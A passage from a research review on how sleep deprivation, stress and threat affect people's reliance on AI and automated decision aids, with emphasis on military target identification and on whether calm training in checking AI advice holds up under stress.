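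The tired students moved further toward the mediocre adviser than the rested students did, but neither group was much more accurate than that adviser. Before seeing any advice, the tired students were off by 52% and the rested students by 46%. Someone whose own estimate is about as bad as the adviser's should usually move about halfway toward the advice, so both groups gave the mediocre adviser too little weight, and the tired group came closer to the right amount. The extra weight didn't visibly improve their estimates. With the better adviser, the tired students improved more than the rested students did and ended up just as accurate, with errors of about 23% in both groups.

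These advisers were people, and students may treat a machine differently. A more important difference from the Berlin experiment may be that the students had no way to look up a distance. They could only move toward the advice or keep their own estimate. Perhaps tired people who distrust their own judgment check the evidence when they can and rely on the adviser when they can't. If so, the officer in the command post would check more carefully on a sleepless night if the second sensor was working, and rely more on the AI if the sensor was down. An experiment could test this by giving tired people the same aid with and without the means to check it.

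### When the aid gets worse

In *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making*, a review of the research, Harrison and Horne (2000) found that short-term sleep loss mostly spares complex tasks that follow rules or logic, apparently because people find them interesting and try harder. It does impair people's ability to deal with the unexpected, revise a plan, ignore distractions and communicate well. This pattern helps explain the Berlin result but also limits how far it generalizes. Comparing a diagnosis with a known set of readings is a rule-based task, so the students could get it right at 7 in the morning by following a procedure they had learned when rested.

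Noticing that a good aid has turned bad is a different kind of task, and an experiment at Washington State University suggests that tired people may be very poor at it. *Feedback Blunting* (Whitney, Hinson and colleagues, 2015) compared 13 people kept awake for 62 hours with 13 who slept. Participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to respond to each one or hold back. They learned which numbers to respond to from pretend winnings and losses. The experimenters then reversed the rule without warning.

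Rested people caught on within 8 to 16 numbers. The sleepless group still had almost no success after 40, Ferguson reports in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, the university's account of the study. Lapses of attention couldn't explain this, and the group did about as well as rested people on a test of working memory. Their skin also reacted less to wins and losses, which suggests that the feedback affected them less emotionally. Whitney and colleagues think a tired person may register an error without it much affecting what they do next.

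This was an extreme test. Participants were awake three times as long as those in Berlin, had to respond in a split second and had no decision aid. Some of the difficulty may begin much sooner. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* found that people made poorer use of bad outcomes after only eight hours of sleep deprivation. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, a review, argues that tired people have trouble linking a choice to its result, even though their logical reasoning is largely intact.

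An aid's reliability can change in the middle of an operation, for instance when the enemy starts using decoys. Suppose an aid's error rate jumps from 2% to 20%, a check catches 80% of errors, each error does 100 units of harm and a check costs 5. On average, a check prevented 1.6 units of harm before the change and prevents 16 after it, so under the simple cost rule an officer who had sensibly been skipping checks should now start making them. Over the next 50 identifications, the aid will make about 10 errors. If reports of those errors come back quickly and a rested officer notices the change and starts checking after 10 identifications, about 4 will get through. A tired officer who never notices will let through all 10.

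The same weakness could also lead a tired officer to keep rejecting an aid's advice after a faulty camera has been fixed. Checking every identification avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on knowing how reliable the aid currently is. If there are too many identifications to check, a unit could have someone rested track the aid's errors and tell the night shift when to change its approach.

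### Several short nights

All of these experiments either kept people awake for one long stretch or tested them at an awkward hour. Soldiers more often go short of sleep for days or weeks. According to Stars and Stripes' *Sleep deprivation hurts military readiness despite anti-sleep culture, Pentagon study says* (2021), US service members are twice as likely as civilians to be sleep deprived. No published study seems to have tested how several short nights in a row affect people's use of a decision aid, but there are reasons to expect worse results than after one night awake.

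People can only compensate for fatigue if they notice it. Kayser and colleagues explain that feelings of sleepiness rise quickly over the first few short nights and then level off, while performance keeps getting worse. In one experiment they describe, people allowed four or six hours a night reported only small further increases in sleepiness even as their test results kept falling. The Berlin students knew they were tired, but an officer in the second week of five-hour nights may feel more or less normal and see no need for extra checks.

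The evidence is mixed on whether people notice their own decline, even after a single long stretch awake. Häusser and colleagues cite research in which people's confidence fell along with their performance, which would encourage them to seek help or check more. Smith's sonar operators instead became more confident in their false detections. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported on an experiment in which small teams stayed awake for up to 62 hours. They cooperated less after 21 hours awake, and they increasingly overrated their own effectiveness as the sleep loss continued. A tired officer therefore can't count on an equally tired colleague to notice that the checking has slipped.

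Repeated short nights may also change what people learn from experience. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* reports that people short of sleep pursued immediate rewards and gave less weight to past outcomes. Someone using an AI system could therefore give more weight to one correct identification a minute ago than to several false ones earlier in the night.

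A nap may not fully reverse the effects of sleep loss. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then had three hours in bed. Their reaction times recovered, but they still made more errors from responding too soon or failing to hold back. On harder trials they also gathered evidence more slowly than when rested, which corresponds to a weaker drift in the model of quick choices described earlier. A full eight-hour night restored all of these measures. An officer who reacts quickly again after a nap may still be worse than usual at telling a launcher from a fuel truck.

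### Tired and busy, or tired and talking to a chatbot

Experiments have also barely tested the combination of sleep loss and heavy workload, but one result from Clegg and colleagues gives a hint of its effects. Their participants also did four tasks at once, and time of day made little difference to performance on most of the tasks. But people noticed a red warning light only 64% of the time at 5 in the morning, compared with 85% in the afternoon. The gap appeared only when the main steering task was difficult, and earlier participants had rated watching the lights as boring and unimportant. If an officer with a long queue comes to see checking as boring and unimportant, it may be the first task they neglect.

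In *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, a study of 39 students, Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues (2018) similarly found that those who had missed a night's sleep rated a reading task as harder and were more likely to skip instructions. Skipping instructions, like accepting a machine's advice, saves effort by leaving out a step that may seem optional, though the two behaviours are different. A deadline could also take away the extra time the Berlin students spent checking.

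Brigham and Women's Hospital planned a 22-person trial, *Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures for the Effect of Fatigue-Related Stressors*, to study how sleep deprivation affects the way people use and trust automation when supervising robots. The trial's registry entry lists it as completed, so more evidence on some of these questions may exist.

No published experiment seems to have tested sleep-deprived people on advice from a language model. The Berlin result may be a poor guide here, because those students had a short list of readings that would confirm or refute each diagnosis. An officer checking an AI's summary of 40 patrol reports has no such list and has to decide which claims look doubtful, find the right reports, hold several in mind and notice what the summary left out. This is closer to the flexible thinking that sleep loss impairs than to the rule-following it spares,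 so a tired officer might try hard to check the summary and still miss an error.

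## Does threat or fear change how people use advice?

Nobody knows whether fear makes people accept more advice from machines. A stressful public-speaking test did not change how often military students followed an AI overall. People in a simulated drone war usually deferred to a robot that disagreed with them, but the experiment had no low-stakes version for comparison. No published experiment seems to have measured how people use advice in combat or in realistic combat training.

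Researchers study threat in three ways that are easy to confuse. Some put people in physical danger or try to make them feel endangered. Others induce stress without danger, for instance by having people give a speech to strangers who judge it. Others only describe high stakes, in words or pictures, to people sitting safely at a screen. The officer in the command post faces all three conditions at once, because the drones could hit the post, the officer's heart is racing, and a wrong identification could kill civilians. These conditions needn't have the same effect, since higher stakes make checking the advice more worthwhile, but danger makes it riskier.

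### Stress without danger

The best test of induced stress is *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (McGuire and Bernkopf, 2023), a US Naval Postgraduate School study of 80 people, 75 of them on active duty. About half went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard procedure in which people typically give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of unresponsive judges. The rest did a harmless version. The procedure worked, as anxiety scores rose by almost 10 points in the stressed group but not in the other. The stressed group also had clearly more of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva afterward.

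Participants then predicted the next number in a sequence from three options. They answered, saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. They worked in turn with an AI that was right 90% of the time and one that was right 60% of the time, although the experimenters had described both as about 90% accurate. Each correct answer earned 40 cents, but only some participants knew this. McGuire and Bernkopf measured how often people switched to the AI's answer when they had disagreed with it.

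The researchers expected stress to increase reliance, but it made no significant difference in the full sample. They found an effect only when they looked at the 63 men separately. Among men who didn't know about the money, those under stress followed the better AI less often than the calm ones, by 0.81 standard deviations. Stress made no difference among men who did know. Motivation mattered more than stress. Stressed men followed the better AI 27 percentage points more often than the worse one if they knew about the money, but only 10 points more often if they didn't. Reliance on the worse AI stayed between 51% and 60% in every condition.

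This could mean that stressed people stop noticing which aid is better unless they have a reason to care. But the groups had about 16 men each, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). Participants also answered before seeing the advice, which would favour their own answers if stress makes people settle on an answer too early (premature closure).

McGuire and Bernkopf judge reliance against a poor target. They treat it as more accurate the closer it comes to the AI's own accuracy, which was 90% for one AI and 60% for the other. Participants disagreed with the AIs 56% of the time. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's and spread evenly over the wrong answers, they were right about half the time on their own. In disagreements, the better AI would then have been right about 86% of the time. Even the worse AI would have been right about 50% of the time, and the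 participant 34%. People who couldn't tell good advice from bad would therefore have done best by always following the AI, whichever one they had. So when stressed men followed the better AI less, they were mostly rejecting good advice.

*The Effect of Stress on Reliance Decisions*, a 2019 paper from the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, is the plan for this experiment rather than a second study. It contains no results, so it adds no evidence.

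Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026) of Tsinghua University used a milder method in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*. They had 36 people read a short text about a COVID-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. The severity of the emergency differed between three groups of 12. Participants then made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to buy, and an AI adviser recommended an option after each choice.

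The most stressed group trusted the AI less than the least stressed group did (3.7 versus 4.7 on a seven-point scale), but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted its advice. When buying supplies for a group, the most stressed people accepted 55% of the recommendations that differed from their own choice and the least stressed accepted 30%, though with so few people this difference could be chance. In interviews, half of the high-stress group said they were more inclined to consider the AI's advice on group supplies because they thought it probably knew better what most people needed. None of the choices had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone relied on the AI too much. Yang and colleagues also call their method of inducing stress inadequate.

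Stress lowered reported trust in the Tsinghua experiment but raised it for both AIs in the Naval Postgraduate School experiment, and neither change came with a significant overall change in reliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), a review of six studies, found a similar mismatch between reported trust and behavior. In one of those studies, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk affected people's reported trust more than their behavior.

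### Life-and-death decisions on a screen

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone war. To get participants to take the simulation seriously, they first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They were shown one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

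The robot told everyone that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed, people still reversed their identification 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 students and 67% of the time in an online experiment with 423 adults. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. The students' first answers were right 72% of the time, but only 54% of their final answers were right when the robot had disagreed. Online, disagreement lowered accuracy from 65% to 41%.

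These losses are large, but the participants were not necessarily foolish. Nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right, so they could judge its accuracy only by how often it disagreed with them. A robot with 90% accuracy would have disagreed with a typical student in about 4 of the 12 rounds, and the random robot did so in 6, a difference that is hard to notice. Students who kept their answer after a disagreement had also been more confident in it, rating their confidence at 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Accepting a second opinion on a half-remembered symbol is reasonable if the adviser seems competent, and participants in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

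The experiment also can't show that life-and-death stakes make people defer more, because nobody did the task with low stakes. A fair comparison would use the same flashing images with symbols for things like apples and pears. People might defer just as often in that version, since Shaw and Nave's participants usually followed a chatbot's wrong answers to ordinary puzzles. Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not particularly stressful.

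One result suggests the described stakes did matter. On the robot's advice, people were more willing to change their identification from enemy to civilian than from civilian to enemy. Wrong advice to strike may therefore be less persuasive than wrong advice to hold fire.

The West Point cadets were much harder to sway than the public. Kahn and colleagues compared the 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. Everyone had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of a plane's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong. The experimenters described the adviser either as thoroughly tested or as still in testing. The results below come from the easier rounds, in which people could check the plane against a guide.

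| AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were therefore about half as likely to follow wrong advice. They also changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested (8.5% of rounds, compared with 4.6%). This description made no significant difference to the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human hardly mattered to the cadets.

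Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets reject right advice as often as the public does, but their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed the cadet's own answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should be about 520 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who was already right and kept that answer would then count as having rejected right advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so most of the supposed rejections may have been cases like this, and so the study is better evidence on over-reliance than on under-reliance.

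The study of West Point cadets did not test the effect of fear. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) described one of the study's hypotheses as being about the pressures of battle, but the cadets were answering a survey for a little course credit. The experimenters also did not randomly assign anyone to military training, and they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more familiar. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military today.

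Both experiments asked people to tell friends from enemies, but people deferred to the AI at very different rates. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Holbrook's count only disagreements, while Kahn's include rounds in which the person and the AI were both wrong. But people could check the advice in the easier West Point rounds, and they couldn't in the drone task because the symbols had vanished. Häusser's sleep-deprived students also had nothing to check, and they too relied on their advisers. Whether people can test the advice may matter more than how serious the decision sounds.

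### Smoke, alarms and a robot guide

Evacuation experiments come closer to physical danger. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2016) first showed people how well a robot could guide them, then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, although half had just seen it guide badly. Because that half included only 13 people, the true rate at which people follow such a robot could be as low as about 80%, but that would still be high for a robot that had guided them badly minutes earlier.

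People doubted the robot more in further tests, where it failed in other ways. The researchers wrote that the only way they found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Even then, some people followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) reports that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a feeling of real danger may explain why people respond differently in realistic emergencies, perhaps because frightened people are glad to hand over responsibility.

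But a computer simulation and a smoky corridor differ in more than how much fear they cause. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that people may have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. They also suggested that participants might have known they were in no danger, in which case fear would not explain why they followed the robot. A better test would have the same robot lead some people out of the same building without smoke or alarms.

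Following a robot isn't always over-reliance. Someone in an unfamiliar, smoky building may have no better guidance and could follow a robot without trusting it much. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* nevertheless treats the percentage of people who follow as a measure of both the robot's usefulness and people's trust. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes a more revealing design, in which the robot directs people to an unfamiliar exit farther away, so anyone who follows it passes up a closer one.

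### Electric shocks for soldiers

*Methods for eliciting and measuring behavioral and physiological consequences of stress* (2023) describes a virtual-reality test, built by US Army researchers, that adds a mild physical threat to military tasks. Soldiers first memorise a list of targets, a map and the camouflage patterns of friendly and enemy troops. Then, in a virtual town, they look for the targets, point toward landmarks and decide whether to shoot figures walking toward them. Some figures wear a blend of the two camouflage patterns, which makes them hard to identify. The threat comes from a belt around the soldier's torso that can deliver an electric shock.

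Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, tested 79 male soldiers on two days. On one day, each mistake brought a shock one step below the strongest the soldier had tried beforehand, and on the other it brought a harmless vibration. When shocks were possible, soldiers were less confident in their decisions to shoot or hold fire (3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and decided slightly sooner. But they were no worse at telling friends from enemies (d′ was 1.4 with the threat and 1.1 without it, a difference that could be chance). They also weren't significantly more inclined to treat a figure as an enemy, although earlier studies had found that the threat of shock led people to shoot at more friendly targets.

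The soldiers may not have been very frightened. Their hearts beat faster during the shooting task when they risked a shock, but their cortisol and reported anxiety were about the same on both days, and their average anxiety score was in the range for little or no anxiety. Cantelon and colleagues question whether the method reliably stresses soldiers, and suspect that shocks given only after errors are too predictable. Such shocks also give soldiers an extra reason to answer correctly, so the method mixes fear with motivation, which mattered more than stress did at the Naval Postgraduate School.

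The soldiers had no AI aid in these tasks, and no published study seems to have added one. *Psychological, physical, and cognitive factors that influence tactical performance* examined how traits such as fitness, personality and coping skills relate to performance in 25 soldiers who did the same tasks. Adding an aid would be fairly simple. The display could label each approaching figure as friendly or hostile, with one label in five wrong, on days with and without the threat of shock.

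Soldiers at risk of a shock felt less sure of their decisions but were no less accurate. In the drone experiment, people who felt less sure deferred to the robot more often. Threat might therefore lead people to abandon right answers for an aid's wrong ones, even when it hasn't impaired their own judgment. This guess combines results from two unrelated experiments, but it is worth testing directly in the virtual town.

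### What is missing from combat

The experiments so far each lack something needed to show how danger affects reliance.

| Experiment | Kind of threat | Participants | Comparison without the threat | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire and Bernkopf | Induced stress, confirmed by cortisol | 80, mostly active-duty | Yes | None overall; some men followed the better AI less |
| Yang and colleagues | Induced stress, from an imagined emergency | 36 | Yes | No significant change |
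| Holbrook and colleagues | Described stakes | 135 students and 423 online participants | No | Can't tell |
| Kahn and colleagues | Described stakes | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | No | Can't tell |
| *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* | Staged danger | 26 in the main test | Only separate simulations | Possibly more reliance |
| Cantelon and colleagues | Mild bodily threat | 79 soldiers | Yes | Not measured, as there was no advice |

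Studies of how soldiers think under stress can fill part of the gap. In *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers’ cognitive and psychomotor performance* (2026), Koedijk, Landman and colleagues had 32 Dutch special forces and support troops clear rooms in virtual reality. Experts scored the soldiers' awareness of threats, and the researchers counted shooting errors and measured response times. Tests like this can show how accurate soldiers are without an aid, and whether they still notice, under strain, the kind of evidence that would expose an aid's mistake.

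Studies that find stress harms judgment help to show how much soldiers should rely on an aid, but they can't show what soldiers would do with its advice. Suppose a soldier identifies 80% of targets correctly when calm and 65% under fire, while an aid is right 75% of the time in both conditions and makes its mistakes independently. When the two disagree, the calm soldier is right 57% of the time and the frightened soldier only 38%. The frightened soldier should therefore defer to the aid more often, but may still do the opposite, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

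Findings from civilians also may not apply to soldiers. *Leading the Convoy* found that military and civilian groups experienced a simulated convoy decision differently and made different choices. The threats a laboratory can ethically use may also frighten soldiers less than civilians, which would make the effects of threat look smaller than they are in combat.

An army could get closer to an answer without putting anyone in extra danger. During a live exercise with noise, smoke and simulated attacks, it could plant a few wrong AI recommendations among the right ones and record which staff checked and which they accepted. The same staff would do a comparable task in a quiet room, half before the exercise and half afterwards, so that the effect of practice wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of stress.

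## Does reliance learned in calm training hold up under stress?

Training in calm conditions can make people check an aid more carefully, especially if they see it fail during practice. Nobody knows how much of that improvement survives a deadline, a sleepless night or an attack, because no published experiment seems to have compared trained and untrained people both in calm and under stress. Research on learning offers some clues, but two famous military disasters are weaker evidence than people often suppose.

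### What calm training achieves

Some of the best evidence comes from a series of experiments in Berlin with the life-support simulation that the sleep-deprived students used. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), one group of trainees only heard that the aid could fail, while another also met wrong diagnoses during practice. The second group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Even so, about five of the 24 participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, which is too few to show whether the training made such mistakes rarer.

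The benefit was also limited to the kind of failure trainees had experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, warned all trainees that the aid could fail, then let half of them experience two faults for which it raised no alarm. In the later test, the aid first missed a fault and then, on a later fault, gave a wrong diagnosis. Only 18% of the trainees who had experienced missed alarms overlooked the missed fault, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. But the two groups followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often, and 74% did so overall.

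The earlier experiment showed the reverse pattern. Trainees who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses checked its diagnoses more carefully, but they didn't monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. An officer who has practised spotting false launcher identifications may therefore be no better at noticing a launcher that the AI hasn't marked. If training doesn't carry over from one function of an aid to another in a quiet laboratory, there is little reason to assume it carries over to combat.

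A third experiment tested how long the effect of a failure lasts. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 students work with the aid for either 30 minutes or two hours. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start and gave all of them one at the end.

| Followed the wrong diagnosis at the end | After 30 minutes | After two hours |
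|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, an early failure cut the error rate from 20% to 5%. Among the students who worked for two hours, those who had seen a failure also kept checking more, even after their trust in the aid had largely recovered. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a bad experience affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust.

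The evidence supports that conclusion well for checking but not for errors. Nearly all the difference in errors comes from the students who worked for only 30 minutes. After two hours, three students in one group and two in the other made the mistake, which is no real difference. The early failure may have mattered less by then, or the numbers may be too small to show a remaining effect.

### Courses on using AI

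Newer studies have tested lessons about language models, with mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, what its limits are and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong on half of them.

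Students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right advice, compared with 19% for the others. Overall, they judged correctly whether to accept the advice 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. The longer text seems to have made students more suspicious without helping them tell good advice from bad. They had no time limit, so haste can't explain the result.

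A longer, more practical course did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French pupils aged 13 to 15 spent two hours predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and trying again if necessary. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot. After using a vague prompt that tended to produce a poor answer, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for pupils who hadn't taken the course. They also became better at judging which answers were correct. The science problems were not in the course, so the pupils were applying what they had learned to new material.

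The comparison is imperfect, though, because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who took the course were absent for the test. Those who remained may have been more diligent than average. Two days is also a short gap compared with the months that may pass between a soldier's course and deployment.

Practice is probably the most important difference between the two courses, but warnings alone sometimes help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found in a medical setting that warning people about AI errors reduced a biased AI's influence on their decisions. Puppart and Aru also cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

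Even after a long course, people can still make many errors when using AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 85%. Those who received serious errors in three of the six cases scored 73%, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If all the harm fell on those three cases, the wrong advice lowered scores on them by about 28 points.

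All the doctors in the trial were trained, so the training could have been useless or prevented a larger loss. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some avoided the bad advice by never reading it.

Professional experience doesn't remove the problem either. Hay's essay for the Modern War Institute describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews made the corresponding mistakes more often than crews with paper checklists, and they talked less with each other before acting. A course that trains officers one at a time may miss this drop in discussion, which may leave a colleague no chance to question the AI.

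In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) say more bluntly that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results don't really contradict them, since some trained people still followed wrong advice. But a course that cuts such errors from 20% to 5% would be well worth having if the lower rate held up under stress.

### Measuring what survives

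The useful quantity is the share of the training benefit that survives stress:

surviving share = (untrained error rate − trained error rate, under stress) / (untrained error rate − trained error rate, when calm)

Suppose an experiment finds these invented rates of commission errors:

| | Calm | Under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 45% |
| Trained | 15% | 35% |
| Benefit of training | 25 points | 10 points |

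Under stress, 10 of the 25 points remain, or 40%. Stress also adds five points to untrained people's errors, so part of the rise in trained people's errors, from 15% to 35%, does not come from forgetting or abandoning what the course taught. Researchers are most likely to leave out the untrained group under stress, and without it they might conclude that stress had removed 20 of the 25 points.

The share of training's benefit that remains under stress can also exceed 100%. Suppose training cut the error rate from 40% to 15% in calm conditions and from 60% to 30% under stress. The reduction would be 25 points in calm and 30 under stress. Trained people would still make twice as many errors under stress as in calm, and a commander who saw only that increase might cancel the course even though it helped more under stress, when it was most needed.

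The same calculation is needed for right advice that people reject, or for the total harm from both kinds of error. Otherwise, a course like the one in Estonia could appear to hold up well under stress only because trainees had become suspicious of everything.

No published study seems to have measured how much of the benefit of training survives stress when the advice comes from a machine. The Berlin night experiment came fairly close, since trained students kept checking when they were tired, but it had no untrained group. The West Point study compared people with and without military training, but not under stress. Shaw and Nave tested feedback and a deadline in separate experiments. Combining the two could have shown whether the benefit of feedback survives a 30-second limit, although feedback during a task is not quite the same as training before it.

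One reason for the gap is that the experiment would have to be large. With 50 people in each of the four groups and one wrong recommendation per person, the benefit under stress in the invented example would be 10 points, give or take about 19. That result would be consistent with the training having no benefit under stress or keeping all of it. With 500 people per group, the margin would shrink to about six points, but few armies could spare 2,000 people and few laboratories could recruit them.

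Giving each person more wrong recommendations would help less than it seems, because people learn from the first one. In the missed-alarm experiment, 80% of the people who had only heard a warning overlooked the first missed fault, but 22% overlooked the second. By then they had learned almost as much from the test as the others had from the course. Researchers could partly avoid this by not telling people about their mistakes. They could also measure how thoroughly people check correct advice, which gives many observations per person, although someone can check thoroughly and still accept a wrong answer.

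### Learning under stress and switching tasks

The nearest evidence from research on learning comes from *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* (LaFollette, Frank and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 241 adults played six rounds of a computer game, collecting energy from moving suns and defending a town against zombies. Before every round, half the players put a foot in ice water, did difficult subtraction and faced an unfriendly experimenter in a white coat. The others put a foot in lukewarm water, counted upwards and met a friendly experimenter.

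For some players, colours and sizes kept the same meaning. Red suns, for example, were always the fastest. For others, the meanings changed every 50 moves, although the current rules were always on the screen. In the sixth round, half of the players switched to the other version without warning.

The ice water and subtraction raised heart rate and blood pressure but had no significant effect on scores or speed during the first five rounds. Players who switched versions, however, scored worse than expected, particularly when they moved from fixed rules to changing ones.

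The result suggests that people can learn a game about as well under this kind of stress as without it. It doesn't show that calm training holds up under stress, because no player switched conditions. Players who trained with ice water also had it in the final round, and the others never had it. Giving half of the calm players ice water in the last round would have come much closer to testing the question for military training.

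The difficulty of switching is more informative. An aid that behaves the same way throughout a course resembles the fixed rules, and an enemy who starts using decoys changes them. Trainees might cope better if the aid's reliability changed during the course, so that they had to keep judging it. LaFollette and colleagues cite earlier research in which varied practice slowed learning at first but helped people apply what they had learned more widely. In the 1993 flight simulator experiment, people also caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. Varied practice could prepare people for changing conditions in combat, though neither finding shows that it protects them against stress.

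Players also differed widely from one another. Those who often manage their emotions by rethinking a situation (cognitive reappraisal) tended to have larger drops in performance when they switched from fixed rules to changing ones. LaFollette and colleagues explored many traits and interactions, so this result needs repeating before anyone uses it to select or train staff. Still, a course that works on average could fail some of the people who take it, and no one could identify them from an average surviving share.

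### Is checking a routine or a judgment?

A common argument for drill is that well-practised routines resist stress better than deliberate thought does. LaFollette and colleagues describe research on how people choose actions, either by planning with a mental model of how the situation works or by repeating what has worked before. Stress can shift people from planning toward habit, though people with better working memory seem less affected. Habits are efficient in stable conditions but adapt poorly to change.

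Checking may hold up well under fear or fatigue if it is a habit, but it may be among the first things an officer stops doing if it is a deliberate judgment. In practice it is partly both. An officer has to open the second sensor, look at what it shows, compare that with the AI's identification and decide what to do if they conflict. Opening the sensor can become automatic with enough practice, but the comparison can't become wholly automatic because its purpose is to notice the occasional case that differs from the others.

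The Berlin experiments show what happens when only the first part becomes routine. In the first of two experiments reported by Manzey and colleagues, 18 people followed a wrong diagnosis, though 11 of them had opened all the readings they needed to expose it. People who caught the error had spent noticeably longer on each reading when the numbers didn't fit, while those who missed it had looked at the contradictory numbers no longer than usual.

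In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a person had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Five of the 11 people who accepted it had opened all the readings needed to check it, but four of those five couldn't report them correctly, which the researchers call "looking but not seeing". Three said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much too low.

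So drill could produce officers who open the second sensor under fire every time and still miss what it shows. One remedy would be to require officers to describe what the second sensor shows before they accept an identification, since saying "long vehicle, no launch tubes" takes more attention than saying "checked". An instructor could also stop an exercise just after a trainee has accepted or rejected an identification, as the Berlin researchers did with diagnoses, and ask what the sensor showed. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a habit holds up under stress, but it would at least be clear when it had failed.

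Deciding when to check is also partly a judgment. A trainee who has learned to check "when the AI seems doubtful" has to weigh each case, while one who has learned to check every identification before a strike only has to follow a rule. The rule is more likely to hold up under stress, but only if there is time to follow it. An officer who has one minute can't finish a 90-second check, so drill also has to make the check faster.

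Faster checking also carries a risk. The Berlin students with the most automated aid were more likely to skip the laborious part of a check, which was adjusting the system and watching how it responded. They skipped it mainly on the most complex faults, where it was necessary. People who practise a check many times may learn to shorten it, and because the aid is usually right, the difference will be hard to notice.

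### USS Vincennes, 1988

People who discuss military AI often cite real disasters to show how stress affects trained people. The most famous is Iran Air Flight 655, which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

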